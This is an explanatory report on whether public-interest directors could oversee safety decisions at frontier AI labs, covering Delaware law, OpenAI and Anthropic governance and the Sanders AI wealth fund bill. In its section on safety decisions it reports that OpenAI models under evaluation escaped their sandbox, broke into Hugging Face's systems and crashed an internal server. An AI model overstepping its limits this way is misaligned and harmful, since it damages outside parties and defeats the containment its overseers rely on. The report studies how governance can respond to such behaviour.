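# Could public-interest directors oversee safety decisions at frontier AI labs?

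## What does a company board do, and what would make a director a public-interest director?

A public-interest director is a board member whose job is to protect the public or the company's stated mission, as well as its investors' money. The idea has drawn attention because of frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the leading labs, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), already have directors whom a nonprofit or a trust chose to serve a mission. Some scholars want governments to appoint directors too. Supporters hope these directors could judge risky decisions about training, using and releasing models, and stop them where needed.

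The case for treating frontier AI labs differently from other companies rests on externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people outside a transaction. Anthropic made this argument in 2023 when it described its own governance. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with an AI lab and no way to charge it for the risks it creates. If those risks include national security threats or worse, ordinary corporate governance, which makes companies accountable to investors, leaves out most of the people who could be harmed.

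### How a company divides its decisions

Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are Delaware corporations, as are most large US companies, so Delaware law sets the basic rules. Shareholders put up money, elect the directors, can remove them, and vote on some major transactions. But only the board has authority over the company's operations, according to a corporate law text on Open Casebook.

The board mostly oversees the business rather than running it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's affairs are managed by its board or by people working "under the direction of" the board, and large companies normally use the second arrangement. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Most boards include outside directors, who do not work for the company and serve part-time alongside other jobs. Their work is to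 hire and fire the chief executive, approve big steps such as a merger or a long-term plan, and monitor whether management follows the law and the company's own policies.

A board acts by majority vote unless the company's charter (its founding document, also called the certificate of incorporation) or bylaws require a larger vote. It can delegate a subject to a committee of a few directors. Delaware law lets the committee use nearly all of the board's powers within that subject, though it cannot, for example, change the bylaws. The board can therefore give a safety committee as much power over safety as the full board has.

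Outside directors learn about the company largely from papers its staff prepare. The law fully protects directors for relying in good faith on reports from officers, employees or reasonably chosen experts. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, adds that directors should read what management gives them critically. But the courts generally step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A director can therefore meet the legal standard and still know much less about a model than the people who built it.

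A charter can also give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and only those holders can then vote those directors out without cause. Investors can hold such shares, and so could a government. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company, uses them to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.

### What directors owe, and to whom

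Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. This means they must make informed decisions and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charity's purpose. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflicting interest, even if it turned out badly.

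An ordinary director who wants to hold back a risky model therefore has some room to do so. The director can argue that delay might spare the company lawsuits or a ruined reputation, and a court is unlikely to examine that reasoning closely. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, grant that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, but they think that legal and informal pressures still push managers towards profit. The argument that delay protects the company's long-term value is also weakest when outsiders would bear most of the harm.

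Some companies choose a different legal form to loosen this constraint. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's operating company, which is also a PBC.

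Delaware created the form in 2013, but no court there ruled on what PBC directors owe until July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC that needed capital took financing from two existing investors, whose holding would rise from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent once the debt converted into shares. Current and former stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors cannot make that their only aim because they must balance all three interests, and it dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the court called the PBC standard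 of conduct "slightly different" from the traditional one.

The practical difference may be larger than that phrase suggests, but it is mostly in what directors are allowed to do, not in what anyone can make them do. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This very low bar would protect a director who delayed a model for the public's sake, but also one who released it after weighing the danger and deciding that the revenue mattered more.

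Members of the public cannot use this duty to contest either choice. Under the statute, PBC directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less). The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Owning stock in the company does not by itself disqualify a director from being "disinterested". Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

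OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule for safety and security decisions: they must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this commitment when they allowed the company to restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, regards it as the most important concession the two officials won, but notes that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security."

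A company can also appoint a board observer, who is not a director but may attend meetings and read board papers without voting. Microsoft held a non-voting seat at OpenAI after November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Microsoft later gave the seat up. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board. He sits on that board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safeguards or halt a release, but he is only an observer on the board of the operating company. An observer may learn as much as a director does but has to persuade others to act on it.

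### Which safety decisions reach a board

A safety decision is a choice, made with possible harm in mind, to train, test, use, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to respond to an incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's precautions over a model's life, from research to internal deployment, external deployment and then incident response. The list below follows that order and adds starting training and accepting a military contract.

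1. Starting a training run. Executives and research staff normally settle this. At Anthropic, a staff member with the title of Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Directors may well see the cost of a large run in a budget, but that is a different question from whether the run is safe.

2. Testing a model of unknown ability. Staff decide how to test, how closely to watch, and when to stop. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Not For Private Gain traces a series of staff decisions before and during the attack and could not establish whether the SSC had a part in any of them.

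3. Using the model inside the company. Labs put new models to work on their own research and code before customers see them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. That month OpenAI paused internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, wherever the work did not yet meet stronger security controls. Management ordinarily makes such choices, and directors depend on briefings to hear of them.

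4. Releasing the model. Boards come closest to a real decision here. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees what they decide. OpenAI (2025) has also stated that the committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied on safety, and its chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then send it to the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger.

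5. Answering an incident. Staff nearly always act first. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, internal response teams investigate, contain the problem and look for its root cause. The SSC's known role in the Hugging Face affair is oversight of the investigation afterwards. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken its safety policy, and prompt notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

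6. Accepting a military contract. A large contract may come before a board as a commercial matter. As a safety matter, its route is less clear. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

Boards have more control over the rules than over individual decisions. Anthropic's board approves changes to the scaling policy after consulting the trust, and OpenAI presents material changes in its governance framework to the SSC for oversight. Boards in most industries work this way, and it is reasonable as long as the rules anticipate the decisions that staff will face. Such rules are hard to write for AI models because the models' abilities are uncertain until someone tests them.

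### Mission-appointed and state-appointed directors

A public-interest director can be mission-appointed, meaning chosen by a nonprofit or trust that is bound to a stated purpose, or state-appointed, meaning chosen by a government or public body.

| | Mission-appointed director | State-appointed director |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A nonprofit or trust with a stated purpose | A government or public body |
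| Who can remove | Normally the same nonprofit or trust | Normally the appointing body, on the terms of the law, share or agreement behind the seat |
| To whom the duty runs | The company, including its public benefit if it is a PBC; for a nonprofit's own directors, the charitable purpose | The company, unless a statute provides otherwise |

Appointment by a public body does not by itself make a director that body's agent. A government appointee to the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation would still owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and might have less legal freedom to favor the public than a trust's appointee has at a PBC.

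The two arrangements also have different weaknesses. The bodies that select mission-appointed directors tend to choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. This shields them from investors but leaves few people able to correct them if they misread or neglect the mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the state could plausibly pick the public's representatives, since its job is to protect the public. But they would give it only one or a few seats, enough for information and some voice, because government control of private companies creates its own problems.

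### A test for public-interest directors

To affect a particular safety decision on the public's behalf, a director must learn of it in time, understand it, have the power to change it, and be willing to use that power. Neither the director's title nor who appointed them guarantees this.

Directors need to hear about problems in time to act, which can be difficult. In the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on June 27 and advised that there was no need to stop it. The models' agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. A director who wanted to prevent the restart had three days to hear about the crash and act. A full and honest report at the next scheduled meeting would probably have come too late.

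Understanding means being able to judge whether the staff's account is sound, including whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability or whether a safeguard would work outside the laboratory. The law protects directors who rely on expert reports even if they could not have spotted the flaw, so this protection does not ensure that directors understand what they are told.

Directors' power depends on their votes, their committee authority and their ability to replace the chief executive. That power also has to suit the decision they are overseeing. A right to halt a release doesn't cover a model already in use inside the company, and firing the chief executive is a clumsy way to change the conditions of one experiment.

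Legal documents can do less to secure a director's willingness to act than to secure the other conditions. A PBC charter permits a director to put safety ahead of revenue, and the commitment OpenAI gave the attorneys general goes further by excluding stockholders' returns from consideration. But the director still has to cast an unpopular vote, perhaps on incomplete evidence, against executives who know more and colleagues who want to move on. At that point, who can remove the director and what the director stands to gain or lose will probably matter more than the wording of the duty.

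## Who has proposed public directors for AI developers?

The idea of public directors is much older than frontier AI labs. Christopher Stone, an American law professor, made a detailed case for them in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). Stone argued that the law often reaches companies too late because lawmakers learn of a hazard after the company does. He also argued that fines do little to change how large organizations make decisions. He wanted general public directors on the boards of the largest companies to watch for harmful conduct of any kind. A federal commission would nominate them, and their share of the board would grow with the company's size. He also wanted special public directors, experts in a single problem, for companies that kept breaking the law and for industries with a known hazard.

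Frontier AI labs look most like the industries for which Stone wanted specialists. Recent American proposals, however, mostly start with ownership. The government would acquire shares in the labs and, in some versions, use them to choose directors. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Felix Wu (2026) asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The question is useful because a government can collect dividends without any say over a model, and a special share with a veto can be worth almost nothing as an investment.

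### The Sanders bill: half the stock, and directors to go with it

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have both a financial stake in AI companies and oversight of them. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would put half the stock of the larger AI companies into a government-owned investment fund through a tax paid in newly issued shares. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum gives the example of a company with 100 shares outstanding, which would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the Treasury the same number, keeping the public stake at 50 percent.

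The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. Chipmakers would therefore owe the tax as well as the labs. A company that also runs other businesses, as Google and Meta do, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that business would owe the tax.

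A new seven-member body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. The seats would include one for someone with experience with AI systems, one representing public safety or national security, and others for labor, fund management and privacy. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, could not own a stake in a covered company, and could not work for one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

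The commission would then choose the directors. Sanders's op-ed previewing the bill, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill sets no number of seats but directs the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which depends on each company's voting rules. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. A holder of exactly half the votes could probably fill every seat if the other shareholders split their votes or didn't vote, but would face a deadlock if they all voted together.

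Two of the bill's clauses could also disrupt the public-interest directors that labs already have. The tax applies proportionally to every class of shares, and Anthropic's LTBT elects directors through a special class. Read literally, the bill would give the government half of that class too, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the commission and the trust. The bill also forbids a covered AI company to share directors with any entity that isn't one. OpenAI's operating company shares directors with the nonprofit that controls it and would have to end that overlap. The clause would also exclude any outside director who sits on another company's board, as many do. This looks like a drafting accident in a clause aimed at conglomerates, but it would matter a good deal if Congress passed the bill as written.

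The bill defines the directors' duties much more deliberately. The commission's directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Pursuing those goals would count as consistent with their fiduciary duties even if it cost the company money, and nobody could sue them for it. This protection is stronger than a PBC director's. But the bill does not rank the goals. If delaying a model of doubtful safety might bankrupt the company, a director could cite solvency to justify releasing it or public safety to justify holding it back.

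The bill would give these directors no special powers over training or release. Each would have one vote, like the other directors, and would receive only the information that the company's staff gave the board. The bill does not define the "qualified individuals" whom the commission must pick, so they would not have to know anything about AI. The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter and an account of its directors' significant positions every year, but it could leave out confidential company information, which would presumably include most of what a board hears about an unreleased model.

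Sanders talks about safety mainly in terms of jobs and democratic control. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, such as widespread job loss. He gives the fund's payments to the public at least as much prominence. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

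Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed it as still in committee in August. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. However, Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favored transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. The question was about owning stock, and people who want a share of the profits may have no view on who should sit on the board.

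### The 2026 talks: a stake, but no seat

President Trump took up the public ownership part of Sanders's proposal within days of the op-ed. He spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on June 5, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Neither Lichtenberg nor Roll Call reports Trump mentioning a board seat, a vote or a safety role.

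OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a similar government stake to officials before Sanders went public, according to Lichtenberg, and in April the company had proposed a public wealth fund. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Axios, in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, adds that OpenAI hoped other labs would hand over similar stakes, and that the shares might go into savings accounts for American households. The stated purpose was to let the public share in the gains from AI. Axios does not mention a board seat either.

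A 5% stake would not normally be enough to elect a director without a special agreement, and judging by its existing deals, the government might not ask for one. The LPE Project, a legal scholars' group, points out that when the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it promised to support management's nominees for the board. A stake on those terms would give the government less say than an ordinary shareholder has.

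The talks do not seem to have produced an agreement. A person familiar with them told Axios in July that they were very preliminary, and Axios thought a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest by mid-June, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In November Wu still described the OpenAI stake as something Altman had proposed. The government has meanwhile kept buying stakes in other industries, and by November it held stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026), *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*.

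### Oversight without public ownership

Other proposals would change how a company handles safety without changing who owns its shares. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory board committee on safety. A committee would make particular directors responsible for safety and put it regularly on the agenda, and a company could make the committee as strong as OpenAI's SSC. But a rule that only requires a committee would leave open who picks its members, and a board could fill the seats with the chief executive's allies.

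The European Union already asks for something close to such a committee. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public. Companies that sign this chapter agree to define who is responsible for that risk at every level, including the board. They can do this by assigning oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body, while executives manage the risk and other staff check their work. They also agree to give these people enough money, staff and access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

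The code makes safety a matter for the board at most of the leading labs, which no American proposal has achieved. It does not reserve a seat for an outsider or require that the committee be able to veto releases.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos would put the decision-makers outside the company. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that legislation is too slow for AI and that labs should create independent bodies to rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms. The company could neither withdraw their funding nor remove them without cause. Some rulings would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

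The published reasons are the most valuable part of this proposal. Outsiders rarely learn why a board approved a release, so they cannot tell a careful decision from a careless one. Yoshino and Lemos cite the Oversight Board's record as evidence that this approach works, including more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. They count roughly 75 percent of the recommendations as adopted in whole or in part, though they have an obvious interest in that count. One weakness in the comparison is that the Board's binding decisions concern whether individual posts stay up. It can only make recommendations on Meta's general policies, and releasing a frontier model seems closer to a policy than to a post. Meta can also restore a post it wrongly removed, while a lab cannot undo the harm from a model that helped someone build a weapon.

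*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, proposes purpose trusts as an alternative to state ownership. These trusts would put a variety of public purposes ahead of profit. Directors chosen by such a trust would be appointed to serve its mission, as those chosen by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) already are.

The table compares the proposals that would give outsiders a stake or a say.

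| Proposal | Who would choose | Board seats | Power over safety decisions | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone's public directors | A federal commission, for the general directors | A share that grows with company size | A voice and vote inside the board | The law reaches companies too late |
| Sanders bill | A commission that the president appoints | As many as half the shares can elect | Ordinary board and shareholder votes | Public control of AI, and a share of its wealth |
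| Trump's June remarks | Not stated | None mentioned | None mentioned | Make the public a partner |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | Not stated | None reported | None reported | Share the financial gains |
| Yoshino and Lemos's outside body | The body controls its own membership | None | Binding rulings on some decisions | Legislation is too slow |

### The argument over government directors

Most of the opposition is to government ownership itself. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to Sanders by warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He feared that America might beat China in AI but end up with a Chinese-style system of social control. His objection concerns what a government might do with a powerful technology once it helps run the company, and it applies more strongly to owning half the shares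 than to holding one board seat.

The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, makes a more specific case against the directors. It expects them to put political goals ahead of the interests of the company and its customers. It also thinks they would have influence beyond their own votes, because other directors might change position for fear of government retribution. And it worries that companies would use their connection to the government to win contracts or to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

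Part of this danger exists already. Axios reported in July that the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, so a director at OpenAI has reason to fear the government whether or not an official sits on the board. Government ownership would add a conflict of interest because, as Axios notes, a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit a release. For safety, this seems to me the most troubling objection. It counts more against the OpenAI offer than against the Sanders bill, because the offer would create the financial interest without adding oversight.

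The American Action Forum also objects that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies. It goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since large index funds routinely own shares in competitors. The law it cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars the same person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. But its practical objection is sound. The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct, and that seems hard to enforce when every director must pursue the same five goals. The ban could also hinder safety, because a company could call it coordination if the commission pressed three labs to delay the same kind of model.

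Wilkins and Tucker (2026), of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, give the fullest opposing argument in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They argue that voters have no say over OpenAI's board or over how any lab designs its models, and that shareholder votes and board seats would let officials steer companies from the inside. They point to Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which uses its shares to restrain executive pay and press companies to cut emissions.

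These examples show that a public fund can influence company policy, but they offer little evidence on whether a public director could judge a dangerous model. Wilkins and Tucker also overstate the power of a board seat. They write that a public voice on a board could rescind a harmful management policy on pain of dismissal, but a single director would need a majority of the board to rescind a policy or dismiss managers.

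They acknowledge the risk of abuse more openly, accepting that a centrist government might defer to management and that a Trump-aligned one might use its seats to enrich the president's family. They propose campaign finance reform and want Congress to oversee the government's shareholder votes as it oversees regulation. They would not wait for a better government, because the technology is moving quickly and a later administration can improve a flawed program, as Franklin Roosevelt did with a lending agency he inherited from Herbert Hoover.

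Congressional oversight might well deter open corruption, but it would do less to improve safety decisions that a company makes in days, often on confidential evidence. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a reply to Tucker on a trade law blog, questions whether public ownership means greater democratic control and predicts strong bureaucratic oversight instead. That may be fine for safety if the officials are competent and independent, but it is not what Sanders promises voters.

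*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, praises both of Sanders's goals but favors pursuing them separately, by sharing the profits through taxation and finding other means to steer AI in the public interest. A tax would spare the government the conflict between earning money from a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. It would also allow the choice of safety directors to be debated on its own merits, apart from a $7 trillion fund.

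## How much power would one seat, a majority or a veto give?

Proposals for public-interest directors differ widely in how much power they would give. A board observer has no vote, and a minority of directors can be outvoted. A body that appoints a majority of the board can decide its votes whenever those directors agree. A body with a separate approval right can block certain actions even if the whole board wants them.

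### How Delaware law allows each one

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs boards, does not mention observers, so their rights usually come from a contract. A contract can give observers broad rights. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the settlement that let OpenAI restructure, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may attend every board and committee meeting of the operating company and must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive.

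A minority seat can come with a special class of shares. Even a lone director can delay decisions a little, because a board can normally act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. If one refuses, the others have to meet and discuss the matter.

The company's charter can make a minority much stronger. If releasing a model required six of seven votes, two directors could block it. A charter can also give one director extra votes. Suppose a public-interest director had six votes and six colleagues had one each. The colleagues would have half the votes, one short of a majority, so they could pass nothing without the public-interest director. That director could pass a proposal with a single ally.

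Special shares can also elect a majority, as Anthropic's Class T shares do. At OpenAI, the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the operating company's directors and can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Besides winning a vote on a release, a majority can replace the chief executive, decide what staff must report, and set up a safety committee and choose its members. A minority that runs such a committee has less power, because the board majority that created the committee by resolution can normally dissolve it.

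Approval rights separate from board seats are common in business. Venture capital investors in start-ups often receive both board seats and vetoes over major corporate actions (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). A company can create such a veto by contract, for example. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company promise current or prospective stockholders that it won't take certain steps without a stockholder's consent, "notwithstanding" the board's usual authority. A trust or a government with a single share could hold a veto this way.

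The other way is through section 141(a), which makes the board responsible for the company's affairs unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can transfer some or all of the board's powers to another person or body, along with the duties attached to them. A charter could therefore have a trust, a panel of scientists or a public official decide, in place of the board, whether to release frontier models.

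OpenAI has used section 141(a) to change the grounds for the board's decisions while leaving the board in place. A clause in its charter requires the board to consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions, and the California Attorney General describes that clause as consistent with section 141(a). The statute covers who exercises the board's powers and to what extent, but does not specifically address which reasons they may consider. The clause therefore depends on a fairly broad reading of the statute, which a stockholder who lost money on a halted release might challenge.

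Rights written into a charter are harder to undo than a board resolution. The Delaware Code gives holders of a class of shares their own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change the special rights of that class. A trust that held all of a special class could therefore block an amendment removing its powers, even if every other stockholder supported it.

### A vote among seven directors

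A simple calculation shows how much the number of seats matters. Suppose seven directors decide by majority whether to release a model, so release needs four votes. Each ordinary director votes yes with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the public-interest directors always vote together. Their votes decide the outcome when the release would pass if they voted yes and fail if they voted no.

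A single public-interest director's vote matters only if the six ordinary directors split three to three. There are 20 ways to choose which three vote yes, and each has probability 0.8³ × 0.2³, or about 0.0041, so the chance of a tie is about 8 percent.

The votes of two public-interest directors matter if two or three of the five ordinary directors vote yes. The probability of exactly two yes votes is 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or 0.051, and that of exactly three is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 0.205, for a total of about 26 percent.

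Three public-interest directors decide the outcome unless all four ordinary directors agree. The probability that they decide is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or about 59 percent. With four public-interest directors, the three ordinary ones cannot reach four votes on their own, so the public-interest directors always decide.

| Public-interest directors | Ordinary yes votes at which they decide | Chance that they decide | Chance of release if they vote no |
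|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 8% | 90% |
| 2 of 7 | 2 or 3 of 5 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 of 7 | 1, 2 or 3 of 4 | 59% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | Any number of 3 | 100% | 0% |

McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposal for one or a few government seats would fall in the first three rows, and the difference between one seat and three is large. With one seat, a release that the director opposes would still go ahead nine times out of ten.

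The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. If the evidence is worrying enough that each ordinary director is as likely to vote no as yes, one public-interest director decides the outcome in 31 percent of cases and three decide it in 88 percent. If each ordinary director is 95 percent likely to vote yes, one public-interest director decides the outcome about once in 500 votes. A minority therefore has the most power when its colleagues already have doubts, and very little when it alone sees a danger. The calculation also leaves out persuasion, so it understates the influence of a director who changes a colleague's mind before the vote.

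### What happens when directors follow the chair

The least realistic assumption is that ordinary directors vote independently. They read the same papers, hear the same briefing from the chief executive and know each other's views before they vote. Many also have business or personal ties to the company. In a 2013 opinion, a Delaware court found that six of the seven directors of Trados, a translation software company, were not disinterested and independent in the company's sale.

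Suppose instead that the chair is an ordinary director who votes yes with probability 0.8, and every other ordinary director copies the chair. With one, two or three public-interest directors on the board, the ordinary directors still have at least four votes, so the public-interest directors never change the outcome. Their chance of changing it jumps from 0 to 100 percent when they gain a fourth seat, rather than rising steadily from 8 to 100 percent as before.

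Real boards probably fall between these cases. If the ordinary directors follow the chair half the time and vote independently the other half, the chances that one, two or three public-interest directors decide the vote halve to about 4, 13 and 29 percent. If a board has three public-interest directors, a chair, two directors who always follow the chair and one independent director, the public-interest directors decide the vote whenever the independent director disagrees with the chair, which is 32 percent of the time. With only one or two public-interest directors, one independent colleague isn't enough to help them.

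The choice of the other directors matters nearly as much as the number of public seats. A law that reserved three seats for the public and let the chief executive fill the other four with allies might achieve very little.

### Whose interests an appointed director must serve

The calculation also assumes that public-interest directors vote as a group. Whoever appoints them cannot count on this, because directors must use their own judgment on the company's behalf. Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* gives the example of Airgas, an industrial gas company that its rival Air Products tried to buy in 2010. Air Products won three seats on the Airgas board, but its nominees then joined the other directors in rejecting its bid.

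The Trados case shows the legal danger for directors who favor the people who appointed them. Venture investors had chosen four of the company's seven directors. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million, of which $7.8 million went to management and the rest to the investors, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Recent Delaware Case Highlights Risks for Portfolio Company Directors and Investor Funds*. The ordinary stockholders received nothing, and one of them sued. Because most of the board had a conflict of interest, the directors had to prove that the sale was fair. They won after eight years of litigation because the court concluded that the ordinary stock had already been worth nothing.

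Under the court's rule in Trados, directors must promote the company's long-term value for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders. They need not follow the wishes of any particular group of stockholders, and they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The rule would also apply to a "public" director on the board of an ordinary Delaware company. If a release was legal and likely to profit the company even after counting the risk of lawsuits and lost trust, the director could not properly oppose it just because the public would be worse off.

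A government official on the board could also face conflicting duties to the company and the government. A director who owes loyalty to two bodies gets "no dilution" of either duty and no "safe harbor" when they conflict, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's account of Trados. If a ministry wanted a model delayed for diplomatic reasons, its official could not simply vote as instructed.

In practice, the business judgment rule would protect most votes for delay if the director tied them to the company's interests. This is a poor basis for public oversight because it gives a director who wants delay for the public's sake a reason to hide that argument. A public benefit corporation charter, a mission-only clause like OpenAI's or a statute like the Sanders bill would let the director make it openly.

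### The duty to monitor the worst risks

Directors also have a duty to find out about serious problems. In *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems to them. They can also breach this duty by ignoring warnings. According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), plaintiffs must show that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or disregarded red flags.

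The best-known application to safety came after three people died from listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) set out a stockholder's allegations. Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew of the results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The board's minutes contained no discussion of listeria until February 2015, two days after the company began a limited recall, and even then the directors left the response to management.

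The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations, but the court said this did not show that the board itself had a system for monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). It was also not enough for managers to decide what the board should hear. Directors must make a good faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring risks central to the business.

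Dangerous model behavior seems at least as central to a frontier AI lab as listeria is to an ice cream maker, so a lab whose directors never asked to hear about escapes from testing environments might be open to a similar claim. But it would be harder to show that the directors failed to monitor compliance, because AI labs have far fewer detailed safety rules to follow than food makers do. California's SB 53 helps a little, since OpenAI can face penalties under it for breaking its own published safety framework, as Not For Private Gain points out.

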